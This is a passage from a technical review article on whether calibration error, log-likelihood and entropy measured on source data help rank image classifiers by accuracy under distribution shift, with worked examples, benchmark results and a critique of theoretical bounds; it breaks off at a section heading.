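# Whether calibration and uncertainty measured in distribution predict which models do best out of distribution

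## The question and the quantities it involves

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on pictures that people have already labeled. Such a network usually does well on new pictures collected under the same conditions as its training pictures. It often does worse when the pictures come from a hospital that stains its tissue slides differently, a camera trap in another forest, or a satellite in later years. Researchers call this change in the data a distribution shift. Source, or in-distribution, data come from the same distribution as the training data. Target, or out-of-distribution, data come from a different distribution, the one the network will have to work on.

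Someone choosing a network normally has several candidates and the labelled source data needed to train them. They often have no target labels, because labelling tissue slides takes a pathologist's time and the target may be a hospital that has not yet installed the software. They then have to choose using measurements on source data, and the obvious one is accuracy on examples held out from training. Every network also attaches a probability to each answer, and the quality of those probabilities can vary independently of how many answers are right. The question is whether that quality, measured on source data, helps identify which candidates will be most accurate on the target.

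### Where the candidates and the test cases come from

The standard way to train is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It pools all the training examples and adjusts the network $f$ to make the average loss small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ a penalty for a poor prediction. Developers now usually start with a network already trained on a large general dataset such as ImageNet (pre-training) and train it further on their own data (fine-tuning). Candidate models can therefore differ in architecture, pre-training data, length of fine-tuning, or only in the random seed.

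Most of the test cases come from two collections of datasets. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of seven image classification tasks. Each task has several domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects, and the experimenter trains on all domains but one and tests on the one left out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks and found that carefully implemented empirical risk minimization (ERM) did as well as algorithms designed for distribution shift. This is one reason later studies could build their pools from plain ERM networks and lose little by leaving out the specialized algorithms.

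Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built *WILDS* to cover shifts that arise in real use, assembling ten datasets with help from specialists in each application. Some datasets test models on domains absent from training, such as a new hospital. Others keep the same domains but change their proportions, and these are usually scored by accuracy on the subpopulation where the model does worst. They included a dataset only if the shift caused a substantial drop in performance, so WILDS is not a random sample of the shifts a user might meet. Both collections are still in use, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) treats them as the model for its own benchmark.

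The table lists the datasets that matter most here. Their sizes come from Koh and colleagues and from *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues, 2023).

| Dataset | Collection | Task | What separates the domains | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | DomainBed | 7 object classes | art, cartoon, photo, sketch | 9,991 |
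| VLCS | DomainBed | 5 object classes | four older photo collections | 10,729 |
| OfficeHome | DomainBed | 65 object classes | art, clip art, product shots, real photos | 15,588 |
| DomainNet | DomainBed | 345 object classes | six visual styles | 586,575 |
| Camelyon17 | WILDS | tumour or no tumour in a patch of tissue | five hospitals | 455,954 |
| iWildCam | WILDS | animal species | 323 cameras | 203,029 |
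| FMoW | WILDS | land use from satellite images | year and world region | 523,846 |

### Why source accuracy is the usual rule

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe three ways of choosing among trained networks. The first picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains (source accuracy). The second leaves out each training domain in turn, tests on it, and averages the results. The third uses labels from the target domain, and they call it an oracle because a real user would not have those labels. They note that choosing by source accuracy assumes that source and target examples follow similar distributions. Classical theory gives this rule only modest support. It bounds the gap between a network's source and target accuracy by a distance between the two distributions, and when that distance is large, the bound allows almost any ranking of the networks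 by target accuracy.

The empirical support is much stronger. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. On many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a line once they rescaled both axes with the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a later set of the same kind of pictures, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.997$). $R^2$ was 0.996 for ImageNet and its re-collection ImageNet-V2, and 0.984 for FMoW. Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along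 the line.

They offer a simple model of how this could come about. Labels are $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, and inputs with label $y$ scatter normally around $y\mu$ with spread $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions. The shift multiplies the mean by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and it also pushes the mean a distance $\beta$ in a random direction. Any linear classifier $\theta$ that depends only on the source data then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

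$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{target}}(\theta))-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{source}}(\theta))\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

The right-hand side shrinks as $d$ grows, so in high dimension the classifiers lie close to a line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$. This result requires the random direction to be independent of the classifiers. Classifiers whose pre-training data carried information about the shift could lie above the line. The fit also depends on the covariance of the noise. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.93 when the added noise had the same covariance as the images and 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction.

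### Where source accuracy stops helping

A fit of 0.99 across networks ranging from very poor to excellent is weak evidence of a similar fit among ten good ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Mean source accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Source accuracy did not identify the copies that performed better on corrupted images, because every 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the two accuracies included zero. D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification to mean that a training procedure can produce many networks that perform equally well on source data but differ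 elsewhere. This is the clearest reason to look for a second signal in addition to source accuracy.

The trend is sometimes also weak across the whole pool. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found models with 95% source accuracy whose accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. The spread remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs. On iWildCam, the fit was 0.881 for pre-trained models and 0.536 for those trained from scratch.

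Source and target accuracy can even be inversely related. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, started from ten networks that the makers of Camelyon17 had trained on the dataset with different seeds. They retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes over the data, with ten seeds, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, the retrained classifiers with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. The range of source accuracy was narrow, and the pattern became obvious only with a further batch of classifiers, which were penalised during training for relying on the same features as each other. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the classifiers retrained for ten passes, with all ten networks together, the inverse trends gave way to a vertical line, with the same source accuracy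 but many different target accuracies. Wenzel and colleagues, who had fine-tuned some 31,000 networks, had reported vertical lines and no inverse ones. The choice of models can therefore determine which trend appears. Teney and colleagues also found inverse patterns, to different extents, on four of five further datasets.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, raise a doubt about the target data rather than the pool of networks. They searched familiar target sets for subsets on which higher source accuracy goes with lower target accuracy. For chest X-rays from a hospital system outside training, the correlation was 0.86 over all images but −0.60 over a selected subset of 55,000, about three quarters of the total. For PACS, the largest such subset held 250 images, about 6% of the total. A search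 for negative correlations will tend to find some, so the controls matter. The subsets were chosen with one group of models and tested on another, random subsets kept the positive trend, and the most frequently misclassified images showed hardly any trend. These results suggest that the subsets are real. However, finding them requires target labels, and the positive trend still holds for a user whose target data resemble the full mixture.

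Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) go further in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, which appeared at ICLR 2026. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, which are cues, such as an image's background, that correlate with the label in training but not elsewhere. Under those conditions, the trend between source and target accuracy disappears. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show the trend, and they conclude that those datasets do not test for reliance on spurious features, as they were meant to. If they are right, the usual benchmarks make choosing models by source accuracy look more reliable than it is. Naganuma and colleagues nonetheless found, for 100 pre-trained models, that choosing by source accuracy picked near-optimal networks once that accuracy was high enough. Source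 accuracy remains the baseline, and a second signal is useful only if it adds to what source accuracy already predicts.

### Calibration error, likelihood and entropy

Three quantities are the usual candidates for that signal. For prediction $i$, let $\hat p_{ik}$ be the probability the network gives to label $k$, and let the network's confidence be the largest of these probabilities.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right: of all predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions $|B_m|$ in each bin:

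$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks only at the probability given to the true label $y_i$, and predictive entropy measures how widely the probabilities spread over all the labels:

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\log\hat p_{i y_i}\qquad\qquad H=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\hat p_{ik}\log\hat p_{ik}$$

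ECE and NLL need labels. Entropy does not, so a user can compute it on unlabelled target inputs as well as on source data.

Take a made-up network that looks at five patches of tissue. The logarithms are natural ones.

| Patch | Probability of tumour | Prediction (confidence) | True label | NLL | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | tumour (0.95) | tumour | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| 2 | 0.90 | tumour (0.90) | healthy | 2.303 | 0.325 |
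| 3 | 0.15 | healthy (0.85) | healthy | 0.163 | 0.423 |
| 4 | 0.60 | tumour (0.60) | tumour | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 5 | 0.30 | healthy (0.70) | tumour | 1.204 | 0.611 |

Accuracy is 3 out of 5. With two bins that meet at a confidence of 0.75, the upper bin holds patches 1, 2 and 3, with mean confidence 0.90, accuracy 0.667 and a gap of 0.233. The lower bin holds patches 4 and 5, with mean confidence 0.65, accuracy 0.50 and a gap of 0.15. ECE is therefore $0.6\times0.233+0.4\times0.15=0.20$. The mean NLL is 0.846, and more than half of the total comes from patch 2, which the network got wrong with high confidence. The mean entropy is 0.446. If the labels occurred as often as the network's probabilities imply, NLL and entropy would be equal on average. Here NLL is much larger, which indicates overconfidence.

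A useless network that ignores the picture and gives every patch a 0.6 probability of tumour also has an accuracy of 3 out of 5, because three of the five patches contain tumour. Its ECE is exactly zero, and its NLL, 0.673, is better too. Naganuma and colleagues warn that a network that has learned nothing can have a low ECE, and that comparisons by ECE make most sense among networks that are already accurate. The fixed bins are also a problem, because large recent networks are so confident that most predictions fall into the top bins and the others hold too few to measure well.

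### Ranking networks and estimating their accuracy

To pick a network, a user needs only the order of the candidates by target accuracy. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well a signal recovers that order. Rank the $n$ candidates by the signal and again by target accuracy, and let $d_j$ be the difference between the two ranks of candidate $j$. Without ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

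Suppose five networks rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by source ECE, lowest first, and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by target accuracy, highest first. The squared differences add up to 4, so the Spearman correlation is $\rho=1-24/120=0.8$. Ranking both quantities from low to high would instead give −0.8, so the sign depends on the ranking convention. In the experiment with 50 ResNet-50 copies, D'Amour and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.22, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.47, between accuracy on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings. Earlier work that Miller and colleagues cite found a linear trend on ObjectNet across ImageNet models. These results can both hold because differences between copies of one architecture are far smaller than differences between architectures.

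Estimating target accuracy is a separate task from ranking models. The order stays the same whether the five networks score between 85% and 90% or between 45% and 50%, and a hospital would want to know which. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) point out that the trend found by Miller and colleagues helps with choosing a model but does not, by itself, help with estimating its accuracy. Even checking that the trend holds normally requires target labels. They instead measure how often pairs of networks give the same answer, which requires only unlabelled inputs. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement followed nearly the same line, and they could estimate target accuracy to within about two percentage points on average. On Camelyon17 both fits were poor, 0.263 for accuracy and 0.226 for agreement, and a user can calculate the agreement figure without target labels.

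### Four questions that are easy to run together

Claims that calibration goes with good performance under shift can mean at least four different things.

- (a) Does source calibration predict target accuracy? The same question arises for source NLL and source entropy.
- (b) Does source calibration predict target calibration?
- (c) Do target calibration and target accuracy go together?
- (d) Does entropy on unlabelled target inputs predict target accuracy?

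A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a network ten times to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the initialization, and compared two of the results. The two networks' calibration curves were nearly identical for each of the four camera types in the training data but clearly different for a fifth that neither had seen. This is only one pair of networks, but it shows that equal source calibration does not guarantee equal target calibration.

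It is also unclear whether good probabilities and high accuracy go together on the target. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) follows a model through its saved checkpoints and measures perplexity, which is the exponential of NLL. On source data, perplexity tended to fall as F1, a score for correct answers, rose (correlation −0.94). On the target data, the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities, because growing confidence increased the penalty for its remaining mistakes. This is one experiment on NLL, and ECE could behave differently. Even a perfect association on the target would not directly help someone without target labels, because computing target ECE or NLL requires them.

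Entropy on target inputs is different, because a user can compute it from unlabelled data already collected at the new site. Other methods also use unlabelled target inputs, and some of them do well for reasons that have little to do with calibration. One such method measures agreement between networks, which theory had justified by assuming that the networks are calibrated. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that agreement reached rank correlations of 0.979 on RxRx1, a WILDS set of cell images, and 0.926 on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects, although calibration failed on both.

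A user with only source data can measure source calibration, and so could apply an answer to either (a) or (b). An answer to (b) would predict how trustworthy a network's confidences will be, but only an answer to (a), including its NLL and source-entropy versions, would give a rule for choosing the most accurate network before any target data exist. Testing such a rule requires target labels and many networks. Two large studies have both, one with 12,000 networks and the other with 31,000.

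## What theory says about calibration and accuracy

Choosing the network with the lowest source ECE makes sense only if low ECE and high accuracy tend to occur together. The definition of ECE doesn't ensure that they do, even on source data. With ten equally common classes, a network that always gives each class a probability of 0.1 has an ECE of 0, but its accuracy is 10% and its NLL is $-\ln 0.1=2.303$. Conversely, with two classes, a network that always picks the right label but gives it a probability of only 0.6 has an accuracy of 100% and an ECE of 0.4.

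*JUCAL* (2026) relates this weakness to ECE not being a strictly proper scoring rule. A strictly proper scoring rule, such as NLL, is one that a forecaster can optimize, on average, only by giving the true probabilities. ECE does not penalize a forecaster for failing to tell cases apart. With a finite number of forecasts, such a forecaster can even score better than one who reports the true probabilities. In an example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster who always says 0.5 has a measured ECE that shrinks towards zero as the forecasts accumulate, while one who reports the true probability of each event has a measured ECE of at least 1/3.

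Reporting accuracy next to ECE does not show whether a model's confidences can tell likely mistakes from safe answers. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) demonstrated this with a popular vision transformer in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*. They replaced all of its confidences on ImageNet with a single number, its average accuracy on a separate set of 10,000 images, and divided the remaining probability equally among the other classes. This made the confidences useless for spotting likely mistakes, yet ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, lower than any of the standard correction methods achieved, and accuracy stayed at 85.14%. NLL rose from 0.654 to 1.447, so it can reveal a fault that ECE does not. But NLL is not a measure of accuracy either, since it rose without any change in the predicted labels.

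### Splitting log loss in two

There is still a good reason to expect NLL to follow accuracy more closely than ECE does. Let $f(X)$ be the list of probabilities that the network gives for input $X$, and let $C_k$ be the actual frequency of label $k$ among all inputs that get the same list. For those inputs the expected log loss is $-\sum_k C_k\log f_k$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_k C_k\log C_k$, then averaging over inputs, gives

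$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{NLL}]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k C_k\log\frac{C_k}{f_k(X)}\Big]}_{\text{calibration part}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_k C_k\log C_k\Big]}_{\text{refinement part}}$$

The calibration part is zero when the stated probabilities match the frequencies. The refinement part measures how uncertain the label remains once the network's output is known, and it is small when the outputs separate the classes well. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, credits DeGroot and Fienberg with showing in 1983 that proper scoring rules in general split into these two parts. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) interprets the refinement part as the lowest loss anyone could reach by replacing the network's probabilities without looking at the input again.

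Suppose a network gives half of its tissue patches a 0.9 probability of tumour and the other half 0.1, and that 80% of the first group and 20% of the second contain tumours. The calibration part of the expected NLL is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.9)+0.2\ln(0.2/0.1)=0.044$ and the refinement part is 0.500, for a total of 0.545. More than nine tenths of the loss therefore arises because patches with and without tumours receive the same probability within each group. For the network that gives all ten classes 0.1, the calibration part is zero and the whole 2.303 is refinement, which is the maximum for ten balanced classes.

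Refinement limits how accurate a network can be. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) develops this connection at length, and with two classes a simple version takes only a few lines. Write $h(q)=-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$ for the entropy of a two-way probability. This curve never lies below $2\ln 2\cdot\min(q,1-q)$, and it is concave. If $R$ is the refinement part and the network picks the more frequent label for each output, then

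$$R\le h(\text{error rate})\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{error rate}\le\frac{R}{2\ln 2}.$$

A refinement of 0.500 means the error rate is between 20% and 36%. ECE doesn't limit the error rate in this way, because a model with an ECE of zero can have any accuracy from chance to perfect.

The limits are wide enough that the less accurate of two networks can have the better NLL, even when both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose one network always states a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. A second network states a confidence of 1 on half of its inputs and is always right on them. On the other half, it states 0.56 and is right 56% of the time. The second network has an accuracy of 78% and an NLL of 0.343, against 80% and 0.500 for the first. Its NLL is lower because its confidence separates the reliable answers from the doubtful ones, which may be valuable in a hospital.

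Berta and colleagues describe a case in which refinement and accuracy move together exactly. They use the same kind of data as Miller and colleagues' model of the line relating source and target accuracy, with two classes scattered around $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and a linear classifier with weights $w$. A single number $a$, which measures how well the direction of $w$ matches that of the best possible classifier, determines both the error rate, $\Phi(-a/2)$, and the refinement part, which falls as $a$ rises. The length of $w$, measured relative to the spread of the data, affects only the classifier's confidence, and calibration is perfect when that length equals $a$. For example, a classifier with $a=3$ and length 6 is right 93.3% of the time but badly overconfident, while one with $a=2$ and length 2 is right 84.1% of the time and perfectly calibrated.

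Together, the two models imply that source refinement should rank classifiers by target accuracy just as well as source accuracy does, but no better. Calibration depends on the length of $w$, which has no effect on source or target accuracy. The simplest model behind the line therefore gives no reason to think that source calibration helps predict target accuracy once source accuracy is known.

The NLL of real networks includes both parts, and the calibration part can make it a misleading basis for choosing a checkpoint. Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that the two parts reached their lowest values at different points in training, so the checkpoint with the lowest NLL minimized neither. They suggest comparing checkpoints by their loss after temperature scaling, which removes most of the calibration part. In their tests on 196 tabular datasets, this often gave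 better accuracy than stopping at the lowest NLL, although the results were noisy for small or easy datasets. These experiments involved no distribution shift, so they don't show whether loss after scaling would also rank networks well by target accuracy.

### How temperature scaling can reverse a ranking

A network computes one number $z_k$ for each label and converts these numbers into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides them all by the same positive constant $T$ first:

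$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing every $z_k$ by $T$ leaves the largest one largest, so each input gets the same label as before and accuracy cannot change on any dataset. Only the confidence changes. With $T=2$, for example, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The refinement part also stays the same, because two outputs that differed before scaling still differ after it. Developers usually choose $T$ after training, using held-out source data.

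This is enough to make a ranking by ECE unreliable. For example, if all the predictions of three networks fall in one confidence bin, each network's ECE is the gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy.

| Network | Source accuracy | Mean confidence | Source ECE | Rank by ECE | Target accuracy | Rank by target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.70 | 1 |
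| B | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.62 | 2 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.55 | 3 |

The squared rank differences are 4, 1 and 1, so Spearman's correlation is $1-6\cdot6/(3\cdot8)=-0.5$. Someone choosing by ECE would pick B, whose target accuracy is eight points lower than A's. Temperature scaling can lower A's mean confidence to 0.95 without changing any of its predicted labels. A's ECE then becomes 0, the order by ECE becomes A, B, C, and the correlation becomes +1.

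Scaling all three networks until confidence equals accuracy would reduce every ECE to zero, so ECE could no longer rank them. A correlation between source ECE and target accuracy therefore depends partly on how the developers adjusted their networks after training. Source accuracy ranks the three correctly however they are scaled.

### When low entropy means low error

Entropy measures how sure a network is, so it is informative about the network's mistakes only to the extent that confidence matches accuracy. If a network is fully calibrated, its mean entropy equals its expected NLL, and the calibration part of the loss is zero. Source entropy then gives the refinement part without any labels, and the limits on the error rate given above apply to it directly. The connection between entropy and error rate is looser with many classes, because entropy also depends on how the network divides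 the remaining probability. With ten classes, a confidence of 0.6 gives an entropy of 0.673 if one other label gets the remaining 0.4, and 1.552 if all nine share it equally.

Ranking networks correctly doesn't require full calibration. In the table, A is overconfident by four points, but it is also the most confident network, followed by B and then C. If each network gave every input of a two-class task its mean confidence, the entropies would be 0.056 for A, 0.303 for B and 0.386 for C. Choosing the lowest would pick the right network both before and after A is scaled. Entropy can work whenever the candidates differ less in overconfidence than in accuracy.

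It fails when they are larger. If a fourth network, D, has a source accuracy of 0.80 and a mean confidence of 0.995, its entropy on the same assumptions is 0.031, the lowest of the four, although it makes the most mistakes on source data. Ordinary training can produce networks like D. Once a network separates its training images well, it can still reduce the training loss by becoming more confident, and that confidence carries over to new images, including those it gets wrong. Entropy then depends on how long the network was trained as well as how good it is.

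The same reasoning applies to entropy on unlabelled target inputs, except that the network has to be calibrated on the target. Its mean confidence there would then equal its target accuracy, which is why *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) treats calibration and the prediction of accuracy under shift as closely related problems. For a network calibrated on source data, the reasoning therefore holds only if that calibration carries over to the target.

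### Why calibration can break when the inputs change

Calibration concerns averages, so a change in the mix of inputs can make a calibrated network miscalibrated. Suppose a network gives a 0.8 probability of tumour to both sharp patches, 95% of which contain a tumour, and blurred patches, 65% of which do. If the source hospital supplies equal numbers of each, the overall frequency is 80% and the network looks perfectly calibrated at that score. Another hospital has an older scanner, and four fifths of its patches that get this score are blurred. The frequency there is $0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.65=0.71$, nine points below the stated probability, even though the network and the relation between patches and tumours are unchanged.

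Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, give the exact condition. They consider covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Write $S$ for the network's output. The frequency of each label at a given output is the same on source and target if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P_{\text{source}}(X\mid S)}\big[P(Y_k=1\mid X)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P_{\text{target}}(X\mid S)}\big[P(Y_k=1\mid X)\big]\quad\text{for every }k.$$

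The condition requires inputs that share a score to have the same average chance of each label in the source and the target. This is much weaker than requiring the inputs themselves to have the same distribution. In one of their examples, the inputs centre on −0.5 in the source and on +0.5 in the target, but both the network's score and the true probability depend only on the distance from zero, so calibration error is identical in the two. The network is miscalibrated in both, since inputs with a score of 0.75 have a true probability of 0.5.

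Source ECE can't be used to tell whether the condition will hold, because it measures only the average within each score, and the condition depends on how much the inputs that share a score differ. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) isolates this quantity by splitting the refinement part into information lost when the network compresses an input into a score and uncertainty that no network could remove. In the tumour example, if only sharpness matters, mixing the two kinds of patch adds 0.077 to the log loss. A calibrated network that lost no information would stay calibrated under any covariate shift, since all inputs with a given score would have the same chance of each label.

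ECE can change even if the frequencies at each score do not. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) has a simulation in which the true probability of a positive label is $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and the model gives $1/(1+e^{-5x})$. Both are 0.5 at $x=0$, but at $x=0.5$ the model gives 0.924 and the true probability is 0.622. ECE varied clearly as the simulated inputs moved along the line, although the gap between the model's probability and the true one was fixed at each $x$. If a source set has no inputs from the region where a network is overconfident, the network will look better calibrated than it is.

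One way to guard against such averaging is to require calibration within many groups of inputs. According to *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024), a predictor stays calibrated under covariate shift if the set of groups is rich enough. A theorem covered later uses a related idea, calibration across several domains. But even a predictor guaranteed to be calibrated on the target can be inaccurate there. The network that gives ten classes 0.1 each is perfectly calibrated on any target with ten balanced classes, yet it is right only 10% of the time.

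### Calibration and the generalization gap

Some theory does favour a link. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, start from an inequality that always holds, with "test" meaning held-out source data:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}}\le\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}+\left|\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}}-\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}\right|$$

They then claim that when a network is trained on log loss, its ECE on the training images stays close to zero throughout training, even while it still gets many of them wrong. They also claim that the network's ECE differs between training and test images by no more than its error rate does. If both claims hold, source ECE is at most about as large as the generalization gap, the amount by which test error exceeds training error.

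They present these as informal observations that are not universally true. They ran the main experiments on a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with two classes, cars and trucks, and no data augmentation, and repeated them with ten classes. Some networks trained on a fixed set of up to 10,000 images until they fitted it, and others received new images in every pass. The pattern held for convolutional networks, vision transformers and other architectures.

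Later theory helps explain both claims. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) proves that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of its outputs alone would lower its expected loss. A network can reach that point long before it is accurate, which fits the low ECE on training images early in training. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) bounds the expected difference between training and test ECE using a measure of information rather than the gap in error rates.

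A low ECE does not generally mean high accuracy. A network with a training error of 40% and a test error of 41% should have an ECE of at most about 0.01, yet it is a poor network. Carrell and colleagues found that ECE stayed at or below 0.05 over a wide range of test errors in networks that received new images in every pass. In networks that fitted a fixed training set, ECE rose almost linearly with test error. Carrell and colleagues explain that such a network becomes more and more confident, and in the limit, where confidence is 1 everywhere, its ECE equals its test error, $1-\text{accuracy}$. Ranking by ECE is then the same as ranking by source accuracy. Entropy cannot rank the candidates in this case because it is close to zero for all of them.

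Source ECE may therefore look useful in one pool and useless in another, depending on how far the networks have been trained past the point of fitting their data. It can mislead in a mixed pool, where an early checkpoint with 20% error and an ECE of 0.03 would rank above a finished network with 5% error and an ECE of 0.05. These experiments also involved no distribution shift. The inequality still holds with target ECE on the left, but the two claims do not limit how much source and target ECE can differ.

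### The bound of Oh and colleagues

Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, address the target directly. They wanted to fine-tune CLIP, a network that matches images with text, without damaging its performance on unfamiliar images, and they derived a bound to guide the method. Let $h(x)$ be the probability of a positive label in a two-class problem. Their measure of calibration error, $\varepsilon$, is the mean squared difference between $h$ and a calibrated reference predictor. With high probability,

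$$\varepsilon_{\text{target}}(h)\le\varepsilon_{\text{source}}(h)+\frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}}+\Delta+(\text{a sampling term}).$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix after rescaling each feature to a variance of 1. It is small when some features nearly duplicate others. $\Delta$ is the lowest combined source and target error that any predictor of the same type achieves. A companion inequality has the same right-hand side and, on the left,

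$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[(h(x)-y)^2]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[c(x)^2]-1,$$

where $c(x)$ is the actual frequency of positive labels among inputs that get the score $h(x)$. Oh and colleagues conclude that source calibration error and the singular-value term together limit both the calibration error and the classification error on the target.

The result assumes covariate shift and a predictor that is a sum of functions of single features. It also assumes that each feature has the same distribution in both domains and that every pair of features is jointly normal. Oh and colleagues defend the normality assumption by citing results on infinitely wide networks, but they acknowledge that real networks may not satisfy it.

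The larger problem is that the second term is big enough to make both inequalities hold for every network, whatever its source calibration, and in that sense they rule nothing out. Features with a variance of 1 have a covariance matrix whose singular values average 1, so the smallest is at most 1 and $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is at least $d$. The left-hand side of each inequality can never exceed 1, because it involves only numbers between 0 and 1. In their synthetic experiment, Oh and colleagues report values of $\sigma_{\min}$ between 2.09 and 6.60, which are impossible under the theorem's definition, so they must have computed it on another scale. They themselves describe the bound as seeming "quite loose" and rely on experiments to support their claim.

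The proof also assumes that squared error obeys the triangle inequality, but it does not. The squared distance from 0 to 1 is 1, while the squared distances from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 add up to only $0.25+0.25=0.5$. Extra constant factors would repair that step but loosen the bound further. The companion inequality also does not limit classification error by itself. A predictor that outputs 0.5 for every input in a balanced problem has a squared error of 0.25 and a $c^2$ of 0.25, so its left-hand side is −0.5 and it easily satisfies the inequality even though it performs at chance.

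Even a tight and correct upper bound would not be enough to rank networks. If theory guarantees that one network's target error is below 0.30 and another's is below 0.40, the true errors could still be 0.28 and 0.12. Ranking them also requires lower bounds, and ranges that do not overlap. A bound can still suggest what to try, and the resulting method averaged 62.55% accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet, compared with 61.04% for the best competing method.

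The experiments give a small direct test of source ECE as a ranking signal. For the five fine-tuning methods in the main comparison, ranking by source ECE gives a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with average target accuracy, and ranking by source accuracy gives 0.8. With five networks, that difference is a single swap of adjacent ranks. Oh and colleagues also tested five strengths of self-distillation, the part of their method meant to improve calibration. Between the third setting and the strongest, source ECE worsened from 0.039 to 0.063 while target accuracy rose slightly, from 62.21% to 62.54%. Across all five settings, ranking by source ECE gives a correlation of 0.5 with target accuracy, and ranking by source accuracy gives the same order.

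## Twelve thousand networks trained by one recipe

Theory gives no firm reason to expect source entropy or source calibration to identify the networks that will be most accurate on the target. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) tested source entropy, among other measures, on about 12,000 networks in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. They started from the DomainBed result that plain ERM performs about as well as algorithms designed for distribution shift, and asked what distinguishes the ERM networks that do well on the target from those that don't. They wanted clues for future theory and say they did not aim to build a practical selection rule.

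### The networks and the scoring

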